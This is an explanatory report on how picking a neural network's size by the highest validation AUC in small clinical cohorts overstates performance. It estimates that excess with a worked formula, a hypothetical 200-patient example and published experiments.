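# Choosing a neural network's size by validation AUC in small clinical datasets: how much the reported performance is inflated, and how to prevent it

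## Network size, validation AUC and optimism: the basic ideas

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood results and scan measurements, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Most such models used to be regressions, but many are now neural networks, and researchers must choose a network's size before training it. A common method is to train networks of many sizes, score each on patients it was not trained on, and keep the one with the highest score. The usual score is the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above patients who do not. In a small study, the highest of many AUCs is partly due to luck, so the chosen network will on average perform worse on new patients than its score suggests.

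### Layers, weights and the grid

In a hypothetical cohort of 200 patients, 60 have the outcome (events) and 140 do not (non-events). The investigators recorded 20 predictors for each patient and want a neural network that uses them to estimate the probability of the outcome.

The network consists of neurons in layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. The neurons in the first hidden layer receive the 20 predictors, and each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. A single output neuron converts the last hidden layer's outputs into a probability. Network size means the number of hidden layers and the number of neurons in each. Training adjusts the weights (which here include the constants) to make the predicted probabilities fit the known outcomes of the training patients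 as closely as possible.

The number of weights in a network depends on the number of inputs and the size of each layer. With 20 inputs, one hidden layer of 10 neurons has 20 × 10 weights and 10 constants, and the output neuron adds 10 weights and one constant, for a total of 221 weights, counting the constants. With five hidden layers of 200 neurons each, the first layer has 20 × 200 + 200 = 4,200 weights, each of the next four has 200 × 200 + 200 = 40,200, and the output neuron has 201, for a total of 165,201. Almost all of these come from the connections between the wide layers. Five layers of 10 neurons have only 661 weights.

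All of these networks are large for a dataset with 60 events. The smallest has 3.7 weights per event and more weights than the cohort has patients, and the largest has about 2,750 weights per event. A logistic regression on the same predictors would have 21 coefficients. The number of weights is only a rough guide to the risk of overfitting, because how readily a learning procedure fits noise also depends on how it searches the models available to it, as Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*.

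The numbers of layers and neurons are hyperparameters, which investigators set before training, whereas the weights are learned during training. Sauer and colleagues point out that decisions about preparing the data are hyperparameters too. A team that tries two ways of filling in missing blood results and keeps the one that scores better is tuning a hyperparameter, even if the team doesn't describe it that way.

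In the example, the investigators consider networks with 1 to 5 hidden layers and 10, 20, 50, 100 or 200 neurons in each layer. This gives a grid of 25 configurations. A grid search trains and scores all 25 and keeps the best.

### AUC, pair by pair

The AUC is the share of all pairs of one event and one non-event in which the model gave the event the higher probability. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained to radiologists why this share equals the area under the curve, and set out the scoring rule, in which a correctly ordered pair scores 1, a tie scores ½ and a pair in the wrong order scores 0.

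Suppose a model gives three events the probabilities 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, and four non-events 0.70, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. There are twelve pairs.

| | Non-event, 0.70 | Non-event, 0.40 | Non-event, 0.30 | Non-event, 0.10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event, 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Event, 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Event, 0.40 | 0 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2½ |

The sum is 9½ out of 12, which gives an AUC of 0.79. A model that ranks at random gets 0.5 on average, and one that ranks every event above every non-event gets 1. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every predicted probability by 100 would not change the AUC, though the probabilities would then be useless in clinical practice. They add that no AUC is high enough by itself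 to show that a model is useful.

The number of pairs makes an AUC look more reliable than it is. If the non-event at 0.70 had scored 0.50 instead, the AUC in the table would have been 10½ out of 12, or 0.88, a change of 0.08 from one patient. Larger samples have the same problem to a lesser degree. Forty patients from the cohort, 12 of them events, yield 12 × 28 = 336 pairs, but each event is in a twelfth of them, so a single event dropping from the top of the ranking to the bottom still lowers the AUC by 0.08.

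### Training, validation and test patients

Investigators want to know a fitted network's true AUC, which is the AUC it would have on unlimited new patients from the same population. They cannot observe this, so they estimate it from the patients they have. The reliability of this estimate depends on what else they used those patients for.

In the simplest design, researchers divide the cohort into three groups, for example 120 patients for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing, with 36, 12 and 12 events. They fit each network's weights on the training patients, choose one of the 25 configurations using the validation patients, and use the test patients only once, at the end, to evaluate the chosen network. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) count patients used to choose a hyperparameter as development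 data and reserve the word "test" for data with no role in development.

In machine learning, "validation" refers to the data used to choose between configurations, but in clinical research, internal validation means an independent evaluation of a model after that choice. Van Calster and colleagues state explicitly that it does not refer to model selection. A clinician who reads "validation AUC 0.82" may therefore mistake the score used to select the model for an independent evaluation of the finished model. In this report, "validation AUC" always has the machine-learning sense.

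Forty validation patients are very few, so most small studies prefer k-fold cross-validation, which uses every patient for validation once. With k = 5, the investigators divide the 200 patients into five folds of 40, each with 12 events. For each configuration, they train on four folds (160 patients, 48 events), predict the fifth, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. Every patient then has a prediction from a network trained without that patient's data. The whole grid takes 25 × 5 = 125 training runs, and usually one more to retrain the chosen configuration on all 200 patients.

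Some investigators turn the predictions into one AUC by averaging the five folds' AUCs, which compares patients only within a fold, for a total of 5 × 336 = 1,680 pairs. Others pool the predictions first and compare all 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs, as Demircioğlu (2026) did for simple cross-validation in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*. Either result is a validation AUC if it was used to choose the configuration.

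Cross-validation also has a small pessimistic bias. Each network learned from 160 patients, while the final one will learn from 200 and should be slightly better. This bias can hide part of the optimism that comes from choosing the best-scoring network, but it doesn't remove the cause.

### Overfitting, selection optimism and selection loss

Suppose the best of the 25 configurations in the grid has two layers of 20 neurons and a true AUC of 0.78, but by chance its validation AUC is 0.77. A larger network, with four layers of 100 neurons, has a true AUC of only 0.75, but its validation AUC is 0.82, the highest of the 25. Its AUC on the training patients is 0.99. The investigators choose this larger network and report an AUC of 0.82.

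The drop from 0.99 to 0.75 is due to overfitting of the weights. They fit peculiarities of the training patients that other patients do not share. Validation data reveal this because fitting those peculiarities does not improve predictions for patients who were not used in training. Overfitting of the weights therefore makes the network worse without making the validation AUC too high.

Leaving aside the slight pessimism of cross-validation, each of the 25 validation AUCs is by itself a fair estimate, as likely to err downwards as upwards. The highest of them tends to be too high, because a configuration that happened to suit the validation patients had a better chance of coming first. Here the excess is 0.82 − 0.75 = 0.07. A single gap mixes the effect of selection with ordinary chance, so selection optimism is defined as the average gap over many repetitions of the same study.

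Noise also led the investigators to choose the wrong network. Its true AUC is 0.75, while the best configuration's is 0.78, so the selection loss is 0.03. Noise causes both selection loss and optimism, but optimism can occur without loss. If all 25 configurations had the same true AUC, the loss would be zero whichever one was chosen, but the winner's validation AUC would still be too high.

The literature uses several names for these effects. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) explains that overfitting the selection criterion produces a worse model and then an optimistic estimate of its performance. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) gives the most exact definitions. "Meta-overfitting" is the gap between the selected configuration's validation score and its true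 performance, and "test regret" is the difference in true performance between that configuration and the best one tried. The paper's main quantity, "overtuning", is narrower than test regret because it compares the selected configuration only with those that had the best validation score at some earlier point in the search. Meta-overfitting is necessary but not sufficient for overtuning.

Overtuning is more common than researchers had assumed, though usually mild. Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning experiments, looking at the runs in which tuning had offered a measurable gain. About 40% of those runs had some overtuning, and in about 10% the search ended with a configuration worse than the one it started with. They treat the validation gap as a side issue, which is reasonable for their purposes because a search uses validation scores only to rank configurations,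 and the ranking doesn't change if all the scores are too high by the same amount.

A reader of a medical paper, by contrast, needs the absolute value of one AUC, not the ranking of 25 networks. Whether that AUC is inflated depends on which patients it was calculated on. If they were the training patients, overfitting inflates it, and Sauer and colleagues report that papers presenting new models still often give only such figures. If they were the patients used to choose the winning network, selection optimism inflates it. An AUC from an untouched test set is free of both problems. Selection loss does not inflate any of these figures, but it means that patients get a weaker model than the same data could have provided.

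### Leakage

Selection optimism is easy to confuse with leakage, which occurs when information about the patients reserved for scoring reaches the model while it is being built. Suppose the 20 predictors in the example were chosen from a list of 500, and the investigators tested all 500 against the outcome in all 200 patients and kept the best 20 before making the folds. Data from every validation patient would then have influenced the choice of predictors, so all 25 validation AUCs would be too high. The same would happen in a study with one network and no grid. Selection optimism arises only when there are several candidates to choose from, and it doesn't bias each candidate's AUC considered separately.

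Leakage is often the larger error, at least where candidate predictors outnumber patients. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021) compared two versions of the same search on ten public datasets from radiomics, a field that predicts outcomes from hundreds or thousands of measurements extracted from medical scans. One version chose predictors using all patients before cross-validation, and the other chose them afresh within each training part. Choosing predictors before cross-validation raised the best AUC in all ten datasets, by between 0.02 and 0.149 and by 0.09 on average. In one lung cancer dataset of 183 patients, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.77. Both versions reported the highest AUC from a search, so both include selection optimism, and the difference between them comes mainly from the leak. The effect grew with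 the number of predictors per patient. It should be much smaller in a study that really did begin with 20 predictors for 200 patients, though none of the ten datasets had a ratio that low.

Researchers differ on whether to separate selection optimism from leakage. Sauer and colleagues count it as leakage when investigators report the score from the folds that chose the hyperparameters, which would make selection optimism a form of leakage. Cawley and Talbot call the two biases essentially analogous and recommend the same remedy for both, repeating every data-driven step within each training part. The distinction is still useful because a study can make either error without the other, and *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* (Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues, 2014) lists them as separate pitfalls. There is also some disagreement about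 what is safe to do before splitting the data. Krstajic and colleagues see no harm in first discarding predictors that hardly vary, since this doesn't use the outcome, but Sauer and colleagues would allow only steps that estimate nothing from the data.

### Choosing and assessing since 1974

By 1931, researchers were already splitting samples at random to check their predictions, according to Stone's *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (1974). Stone clearly separated two uses of cross-validation, choosing a predictor and assessing the one chosen, and Krstajic and colleagues credit him as the first to do so. To choose a predictor, the analyst leaves out each case in turn and sees which candidate predicts the omitted cases best. To assess the choice, the analyst leaves out one case, repeats the entire choice on the remaining cases (which means leaving out a second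 case, in turn, from those), and only then predicts the first. Stone called this a "two-deep" analysis; it is now usually called nested cross-validation. In a footnote, he says he avoided the word "validation" in favour of "assessment" because "validation" has "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

Stone's distinction protects the reported figure. Andrew Ng's 1997 paper, *Preventing "Overfitting" of Cross-Validation data*, examined the choice itself. It was already folklore that picking the best of many candidates on noisy validation data could overfit those data, and Ng explained how. Surprisingly, a candidate with a higher validation error can be the better pick, and Ng proposed an algorithm for finding one.

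## Why the highest AUC in a grid is too high, and how to estimate the excess beforehand

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) gives a short argument for why inflation of the winner's score is so hard to avoid. Suppose that all K configurations have the same true AUC, and that each validation AUC is median-unbiased, meaning that it has a ½ chance of falling below the true AUC and a ½ chance of falling above it. If the errors are independent, all K fall below with probability (½)^K, so at least one falls above with probability 1 − (½)^K. That is 75% for two configurations and 97% for five. With the 25 configurations of the example, the chance that no validation AUC exceeds the true AUC is about one in 33 million.

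Varma and Simon's argument concerns error rates, where the lowest score wins, and they mention only the median-unbiased assumption. The formula also assumes that the scores are independent, but in a grid search they aren't, because all 25 come from the same validation patients. If those patients happen to include several events that are easy to recognise, every network scores well. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.8 between the scores, the chance that at least one score exceeds its network's true AUC falls to about 83%. This probability also doesn't measure the size of the excess, and an excess of 0.001 wouldn't mislead anyone.

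### The size of the excess

To estimate the excess, we assume that each validation AUC equals the true AUC plus a normally distributed error. The standard deviation of that error is the standard error (SE) of the AUC, and the errors of any two configurations have correlation r. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) proves that the validation losses of a finite list of configurations are jointly normal in large samples. The theorem supports our assumption by analogy, because it covers losses averaged over single patients, whereas an AUC averages over pairs of patients.

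Errors of this kind split into a shared part and a private part:

validation AUC of configuration i = true AUC + SE × (√r × Z₀ + √(1 − r) × Zᵢ)

Z₀ and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). All configurations share Z₀, which represents the luck of the validation sample as a whole. Each configuration also has its own Zᵢ, which represents how well these particular patients happen to suit that network. The variances of the two parts add up to 1, and any two configurations share only the first part, so their correlation is r. Statisticians use the same split for other problems with correlated scores. For example, *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) uses it for testing many hypotheses at once.

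The shared luck raises or lowers all 25 scores equally, so it has no influence on which configuration wins, and over many repetitions it averages to zero. The winner is simply the configuration with the largest Zᵢ. Its average excess, the selection optimism, is therefore

excess = SE × √(1 − r) × E[max of K standard normals]

where the last factor is the average value of the largest of K independent standard normal draws. Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get results for equally correlated normals from the independent case, and Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, give a proof for the maximum that takes only a few lines. They also note that elementary functions give the average maximum only up to K = 5. Beyond that, a computer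 has to find it numerically.

| Configurations (K) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average maximum | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.97 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The factor grows slowly with the number of configurations. Cutting the grid from 25 configurations to 5 removes about 40% of the excess, and enlarging it from 25 to 100 increases the excess by only 28%.

An experiment with far larger searches found the same pattern of growth. Rao, Fung and Rosales (2008), in *On the Dangers of Cross-Validation*, generated datasets of 100 samples with coin-flip labels, so every classifier's true accuracy was 50%. They scored many classifiers by leave-one-out cross-validation, which makes each sample its own fold. The best accuracy averaged 61.9% with 10 classifiers, 69.0% with 100 and 74.8% with 1,000, and a single run with a million reached 85.6%. Dividing each excess over 50% by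 the average maximum for that number of classifiers gives 7.7, 7.6, 7.7 and 7.3 percentage points. The formula predicts that this result is constant, and it is nearly constant from 10 classifiers to a million.

### The standard error of an AUC

The remaining ingredient is the SE, and Hanley and McNeil supply a formula for it. For a true AUC of A, with n₁ events and n₀ non-events,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

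Q₁ is the probability that a model ranks two randomly chosen events both above one randomly chosen non-event, and Q₂ is the probability that it ranks one randomly chosen event above two randomly chosen non-events. The formula needs these terms because different event/non-event pairs can share a patient. Both terms depend on how the model's scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the choice of distribution barely changes the SE. They recommend the negative exponential distribution because it is convenient. It gives Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), and slightly overstates the SE for AUCs of 0.80 or more.

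Suppose the true AUC is 0.75 and, as in the example, 12 of the 40 validation patients had the event. Then Q₁ = 0.75/1.25 = 0.600, Q₂ = 1.125/1.75 = 0.643 and A² = 0.5625. The three terms in the bracket are 0.188, 11 × 0.0375 = 0.413 and 27 × 0.0804 = 2.170. Dividing their sum, 2.770, by the 336 pairs gives 0.00824, and the square root of that is the SE, 0.091. A single network with a true AUC of 0.75 could easily score 0.66 or 0.84 on these patients.

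The investigators don't know the true AUC in advance, but a rough guess is enough because the SE would fall only from 0.099 at a true AUC of 0.65 to 0.075 at 0.85.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 12 events. The term in Q₂, which shrinks as events are added, makes up 78% of the AUC's variance. Doubling the non-events to 56 would lower the SE only from 0.091 to 0.086, but doubling the events to 24 would lower it to 0.069. *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (Minus, 2023) similarly found in simulations that the variability of cross-validated AUCs depended on the number of events rather than the proportion of patients who had the event, so a study with 2,000 patients and 12 events is still small for this purpose.

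Hanley and McNeil also explain when the normal approximation becomes doubtful. They convert an SE into the number of pairs with no patients in common that would give the same precision. The 336 overlapping pairs are equivalent to only about 23 such pairs, of which a model with an AUC of 0.75 would misorder 5.7 on average. If the expected number of misordered pairs is below about five, the distribution of the AUC is noticeably skewed towards 0.5. The validation set of 40 is close to that limit, and because the skew shortens the upper tail, the formula may slightly overestimate the excess there.

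### The excess in the example

The table gives the selection optimism for 25 configurations that all have a true AUC of 0.75. These figures, like the others for the 200-patient cohort, are calculated here from the formula, not taken from a published study.

| Validation data | SE | r = 0 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of 40 patients, 12 events | 0.091 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
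| All 200 patients by cross-validation, 60 events | 0.040 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

With one validation set and r = 0.8, the excess is 0.091 × 0.447 × 1.97 = 0.08, so the investigators would on average report an AUC of 0.83 for a network whose true AUC is 0.75. Many readers would see that as the difference between a fair model and a good one. Cross-validation cuts the excess by more than half without any new patients, but doesn't eliminate it.

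The cross-validation row is calculated as if one fixed model had produced the pooled predictions from the five folds, for a single sample of 60 events and 140 non-events. This is an approximation, because five different networks produced the predictions and each patient's data helped to train four of them. Nagler and colleagues' theory suggests that the approximation is reasonable in large samples. They found that an estimate from a single validation set containing a fifth of the data has five times the variance of a cross-validation estimate, and the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a similar ratio, 5.1, for the example.

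In small samples the true SE may be larger. Cawley and Talbot, citing a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet, point out that no unbiased estimate of the variance of k-fold cross-validation exists. Rao and colleagues' results also suggest that the SE can be too low. If their 100 samples had behaved like 100 independent tests of a fixed classifier, the SE of an accuracy would have been 5 percentage points, and the constant in their results could hardly have exceeded 5, but it was about 7.6. Leave-one-out cross-validation on pure noise is an extreme case, and five folds with real predictors may behave better. Still, if the SE in the example were also 50% larger, the excess at r = 0.8 would be 0.053 instead of 0.035, so it is safer to read 0.035 as the low end of a range.

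### Estimating the correlation

The values of 0.8 and 0.9 for r are assumptions, and the excess at r = 0.8 is less than half of what it would be with independent scores. High values are plausible because networks of different sizes trained on the same patients tend to rank new patients similarly. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports the same effect in image classification, where researchers have compared models on the same test images for years. The models were highly similar, which made the test set harder to overfit, both in theory and in experiments. But 25 networks trained on 120 patients may be less alike than leading image classifiers, because small training sets make fitted networks less stable, which would lower r.

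Investigators can estimate r from their own validation predictions by bootstrapping, which means resampling the patients with replacement. They don't need to retrain any network:

1. Put the predictions in a table with one row for each of the 40 validation patients and one column for each of the 25 configurations.
2. Draw 12 events and 28 non-events at random with replacement, taking whole rows so that all the networks are compared on the same patients.
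3. Calculate the 25 AUCs in the resampled data.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, calculate the correlation between the AUCs of each pair of configurations, and average over the 300 pairs.

The standard deviation of each configuration's 2,000 AUCs also estimates the SE of its AUC, and the investigators can compare it with the Hanley-McNeil figure. For cross-validation, the table has 200 rows and holds each patient's predictions from the networks that did not train on that patient. The bootstrap does not retrain the networks, so it misses any variation that retraining would add. With only 12 events, the estimate of r is also rough.

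Hanley and McNeil's follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), provides an older shortcut for two models. Its table converts the correlation between the two models' ratings of the same patients into the correlation between their AUCs, assuming that the ratings are normally distributed among events and among non-events.

Before the grid search there are no predictions to resample, so the investigators can train three or four networks of very different sizes as a pilot, or calculate the excess for a range of correlations such as 0.7 to 0.95. A single average correlation leaves out some detail, because networks of neighbouring sizes will usually be more alike than a one-layer and a five-layer network.

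The design of the search also affects r, which is high partly because all configurations share the same validation patients. Nagler and colleagues studied drawing a new random split for each configuration instead. If each validation set holds a fifth of the data, their large-sample result multiplies r by 0.2, which would lower it from 0.8 to 0.16 and raise the excess in the example from 0.08 to 0.16. Although this can inflate the reported AUC more, they found that reshuffling the splits often led to a better final model.

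### When the networks really differ

So far all the configurations have had the same true AUC. Real differences between them reduce the optimism, because the highest validation AUC then depends less on chance, but they also make it possible to choose a configuration that is not the best.

Two networks are enough to show both effects, and *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* notes that an exact formula for this case is well known, even when the scores are correlated. Suppose the true AUCs are 0.75 and 0.72, and both networks are scored on the same 40 validation patients. Each score has an SE of 0.091, and the correlation between the scores is r = 0.8. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores is 0.091 × √(2 × 0.2) = 0.057. The true difference of 0.03 is 0.52 of these standard deviations, so the worse network scores higher in 30% of studies. Each wrong choice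 lowers the true AUC of the selected network by 0.03, so the average selection loss is 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009. The selection optimism is about 0.057 × 0.348 = 0.020, where 0.348 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.52. It would be 0.023 if the networks were equally good.

On average, a study would then report an AUC of 0.761 for a network with a true AUC of 0.741, when the better network has 0.75. The reported AUC would be 0.020 too high, about twice the 0.009 lost by sometimes choosing the worse network. The selection loss with two networks is also limited, because a wrong choice loses little AUC when they are nearly equal and is rare when they are far apart. In this setting the loss peaks at about 0.010, when the true AUCs are 0.043 apart. With cross-validation on all 200 patients, the original pair would give a 12% chance of a wrong choice, a loss of 0.004 and an optimism of 0.005.

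Decision analysts call this problem the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, meaning that its true value will on average be lower than the estimate. In their example of three options with independent errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 SE when the options are equally good, 0.54 SE when their true values are 1 SE apart, and 0.21 SE when they are 2 SE apart. The 2006 paper gave the last two figures as 0.22 and 0.05 because of a faulty simulation, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Real differences between the options therefore reduce the disappointment much less than the paper first suggested. At a spacing of 1 SE, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winner's estimate is still well above its true value on average.

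For correlated scores, the relevant unit is SE × √(1 − r), because chance error shared by the networks cancels when their scores are compared. That unit is 0.041 for the single validation set at r = 0.8 and 0.018 for cross-validation. Three networks with true AUCs 0.04 apart would have an optimism of about 0.022 with the single validation set and 0.003 with cross-validation. But in a grid of 25 sizes, many neighbouring sizes are likely to have nearly the same true AUC. The formula for equal networks gives an upper limit on the optimism for a given SE and r, and a grid in which many sizes have nearly the highest true AUC will come close to it.

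### Variance matters as much as bias

The SE appears in every result above, for the optimism and for the loss. Cawley and Talbot made a general point of this. They split the expected squared error of a selection criterion, such as a validation AUC, into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Cawley and Talbot argue that low bias, which researchers often praise in leave-one-out cross-validation, is relatively unimportant for choosing between configurations. The criterion only has to score the best configuration highest, and an error common to every network doesn't change the ranking. But if a score is correct on average and varies by 0.09 from sample to sample, the network that scores highest in any one study may be far from the best. They conclude that a biased criterion with low variance can be a better guide than an unbiased one with high variance.

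They tested this on artificial data, where they could calculate the true error. Their classifier was kernel ridge regression, which has a few settings to tune and no layers. In one experiment, they fitted it to a fixed training set of 256 cases and tuned it on 100 different validation sets of 64 cases each. For every setting, the validation error averaged over the 100 sets closely matched the true error, so the criterion was unbiased. But the individual sets led to very different choices, from models that were far too simple to models that badly overfitted the training data. With 256 validation cases, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones, and fewer models were bad.

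In another experiment, they drew 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and, for each one, ran a search algorithm that adjusted the settings step by step to lower the cross-validated error. That error kept falling throughout the search. The true error fell at first but began to rise after about 30 to 40 steps, because the search had started to fit chance features of the sample. This looks just like the curve for overfitting during training, except that here the settings are being overfitted.

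Cawley and Talbot found the same thing on real data. On 13 public benchmark datasets, they compared a simple version of the classifier with a flexible one that had a separate setting for each predictor. The simple version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never do worse. In practice, it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 predictors, the flexible version had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a much higher error rate on new cases (22.8% against 16.7%), so choosing by that score would have picked the worse model. This risk is smaller for a two-dimensional network grid than for a search over 13 settings, but it grows each time a team adds a learning rate, a dropout rate or a choice of predictors to the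 search.

Cawley and Talbot also measured the inflation of the reported figure. They compared two ways of cross-validating the simple version, one using settings tuned once on all the data and the other repeating the tuning in every fold. The first gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets, and the difference was significant on 11. Most of the differences were small. The largest was 1.19 percentage points, on a breast cancer dataset, and the difference on the heart dataset was 0.24. According to the formula, the differences should be small here, because with two settings and a smooth criterion, neighbouring settings give almost the same predictions, so r is close to 1 and the search has few distinct candidates. These are error rates from a stable classifier, so we can't conclude from them that the inflation would be as small for a grid of neural networks.

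They also found that the bias differs between methods, which can distort published comparisons. They examined a common shortcut that tunes a classifier on five of the data splits and applies the median settings to all of them. On five of the 13 datasets, this favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than a rival method, and the advantage was greatest when the selection criterion was least reliable. Clinical papers often compare a tuned neural network with a logistic regression that has nothing to tune. In the example, selection at r = 0.8 would add 0.035 to 0.08 to the network's reported AUC and nothing to the regression's, enough to make the network look better when the two are equal.

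### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that investigators score each configuration once and keep the network they scored. Both assumptions matter because training starts from random weights, so two runs of the same configuration on the same patients can produce networks with different true AUCs. If the investigators keep the winning network, a lucky start also raises its AUC in new patients. After cross-validation, however, they usually retrain the winning configuration on all 200 patients from a new random start and lose that advantage. The luck of the original starts then only adds noise to the scores. Because each configuration has its own random start, this noise raises the SE and lowers r, and both changes increase the excess.

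Some teams also run each configuration from several random starts and report the best score. Ten starts for each of 25 configurations make 250 candidates, for which the average maximum is about 2.8. If all the scores had a correlation of 0.8, the excess on the single validation set would rise from 0.08 to 0.11. Averaging the ten scores of each configuration would avoid this increase and also reduce the noise.

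Early stopping can add more candidates without anyone noticing. To limit overfitting, investigators often check the validation AUC after each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the weights from the best one. With 100 epochs, the grid of 25 configurations becomes a search over 2,500 fitted networks. Successive epochs give very similar predictions, so the excess is much smaller than for 2,500 separate configurations. But each configuration's score is now the maximum over its epochs, so it is already too high before the grid search compares it with the others, and entering K = 25 in the formula understates the optimism. Using a separate portion of the training patients to decide when to stop training removes this problem.

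Cross-validation also slightly underestimates the AUC, because it trains each network on 160 patients instead of 200. Varma and Simon call this "inherent bias" and call selection optimism "parameter selection bias". The two work in opposite directions. If the additional 40 patients raise the true AUC by 0.01, an optimism of 0.035 leaves a net overstatement of 0.025. The biases can cancel, but only by chance, because the inherent bias depends on how fast the network is still improving with more data, and the selection bias depends on the SE, r and K.

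Varma and Simon add that using a less variable estimation method does not fully solve the problem. Some bootstrap estimates vary less than cross-validation estimates and so have a smaller selection bias, but their inherent bias can be large, and it can be optimistic or pessimistic. When it is optimistic, it adds to the selection bias.

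## How much optimism controlled experiments have found

Researchers cannot observe how far the selected model's validation AUC exceeds its true AUC in an ordinary clinical study, but they can in a controlled experiment. One method is to draw a small sample from a very large dataset, run the whole search on the sample, and test the selected model on thousands of the remaining cases. Another is to use data whose predictors carry no information about the outcome, so that every model's true performance is at chance level. Most of the older experiments used uninformative data. Two recent ones used large datasets, and these are closer to the running example because both selected neural networks by AUC.

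### Searches on small samples of large datasets

The best measurements come from thousands of searches that Nagler and colleagues ran to study how investigators should split their data, and from Schneider and colleagues' reanalysis of the results. The searches used ten public, non-medical datasets with two possible outcomes. Nagler and colleagues set aside 5,000 cases for testing and drew another 500, 1,000 or 5,000 for the search. They trained 500 randomly chosen configurations, picked the one with the best validation score, retrained it on all the cases drawn for the search, and scored it on the test cases.

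They did this ten times for every combination of dataset, sample size, learning method, score and validation design. There were four learning methods (penalised logistic regression, a multilayer neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees), three scores (accuracy, AUC and log loss, which penalises confident wrong probabilities) and four validation designs, for a total of 10 × 10 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 14,400 runs. Each search counts three times, once for each score, so these runs are not 14,400 independent experiments.

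The neural networks had 1 to 5 hidden layers, as in the running example, with up to 64, 128, 256 or 512 neurons in the first layer and half as many in each layer after that. The search also varied the learning rate, the batch size, the momentum and a penalty on large weights, so it covered far more possibilities than a grid of 25 sizes.

Schneider and colleagues fitted a regression to the gap between the selected model's validation and test performance, which for AUC is the validation AUC minus the test AUC. Because the gap can be positive or negative and the regression averages over many runs, random variation largely cancels out. The remaining gap is the optimism caused by selection, minus the slight pessimism caused by training on fewer cases during validation.

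The regression's baseline gap is 0.030, for penalised logistic regression scored by accuracy, with 500 cases in total and a single holdout set of a fifth of them for validation. Scoring by AUC adds 0.021 and using the neural network adds 0.017, which brings the gap to 0.069. Five-fold cross-validation reduces the gap by 0.020, or by 0.028 if repeated five times with new folds. Having 5,000 cases instead of 500 reduces it by 0.026.

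The table shows the sums of these coefficients for a neural network chosen by AUC. The last column shows the sums from a separate regression on the AUC runs only, in which each search tried 250 configurations. Schneider and colleagues published the coefficients; the sums were calculated for this report.

| Cases and validation design | All three scores, 500 configurations | AUC only, 250 configurations |
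|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, one holdout set | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 500 cases, 5-fold cross-validation | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| 500 cases, 5-fold cross-validation repeated five times | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| 5,000 cases, one holdout set | 0.043 | 0.042 |

An investigator with 500 cases and one holdout set who saw a validation AUC of 0.82 should therefore have expected an AUC of about 0.73 to 0.75 on new cases.

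Neither regression includes interactions, so in both, cross-validation reduces the gap by the same amount with 5,000 cases as with 500. This can't always be right. The coefficients of the first regression add up to −0.024 for penalised logistic regression scored by accuracy, with 5,000 cases and repeated cross-validation. That would make validation accuracy 2.4 percentage points too low, far more than training on 4,000 cases instead of 5,000 could plausibly cause. Noise shrinks as the sample grows, so cross-validation has less optimism to remove in a large sample. Adding the coefficients therefore probably understates the gap for a single holdout set with 500 cases and overstates it with 5,000.

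A third regression, on AUC runs with a single holdout set, supports this. Its coefficients add up to a gap of 0.129 with 500 cases and 0.031 with 5,000. (Some of the published tables print the wrong sample sizes beside the coefficients, but the row order makes the correct ones clear.) The 0.129 is probably too high, because this regression also includes runs that drew a new split for every configuration. New splits widen the gap, probably most in small samples, but the regression adds the same amount for them at every sample size.

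All these figures come from only ten datasets, which differed from one another. The standard error of the starting value is 0.004 in the first regression, 0.011 in the second and 0.020 in the third. The safest reading is a gap of roughly 0.07 to 0.13 for one holdout set with 500 cases, and 0.05 to 0.06 for 5-fold cross-validation.

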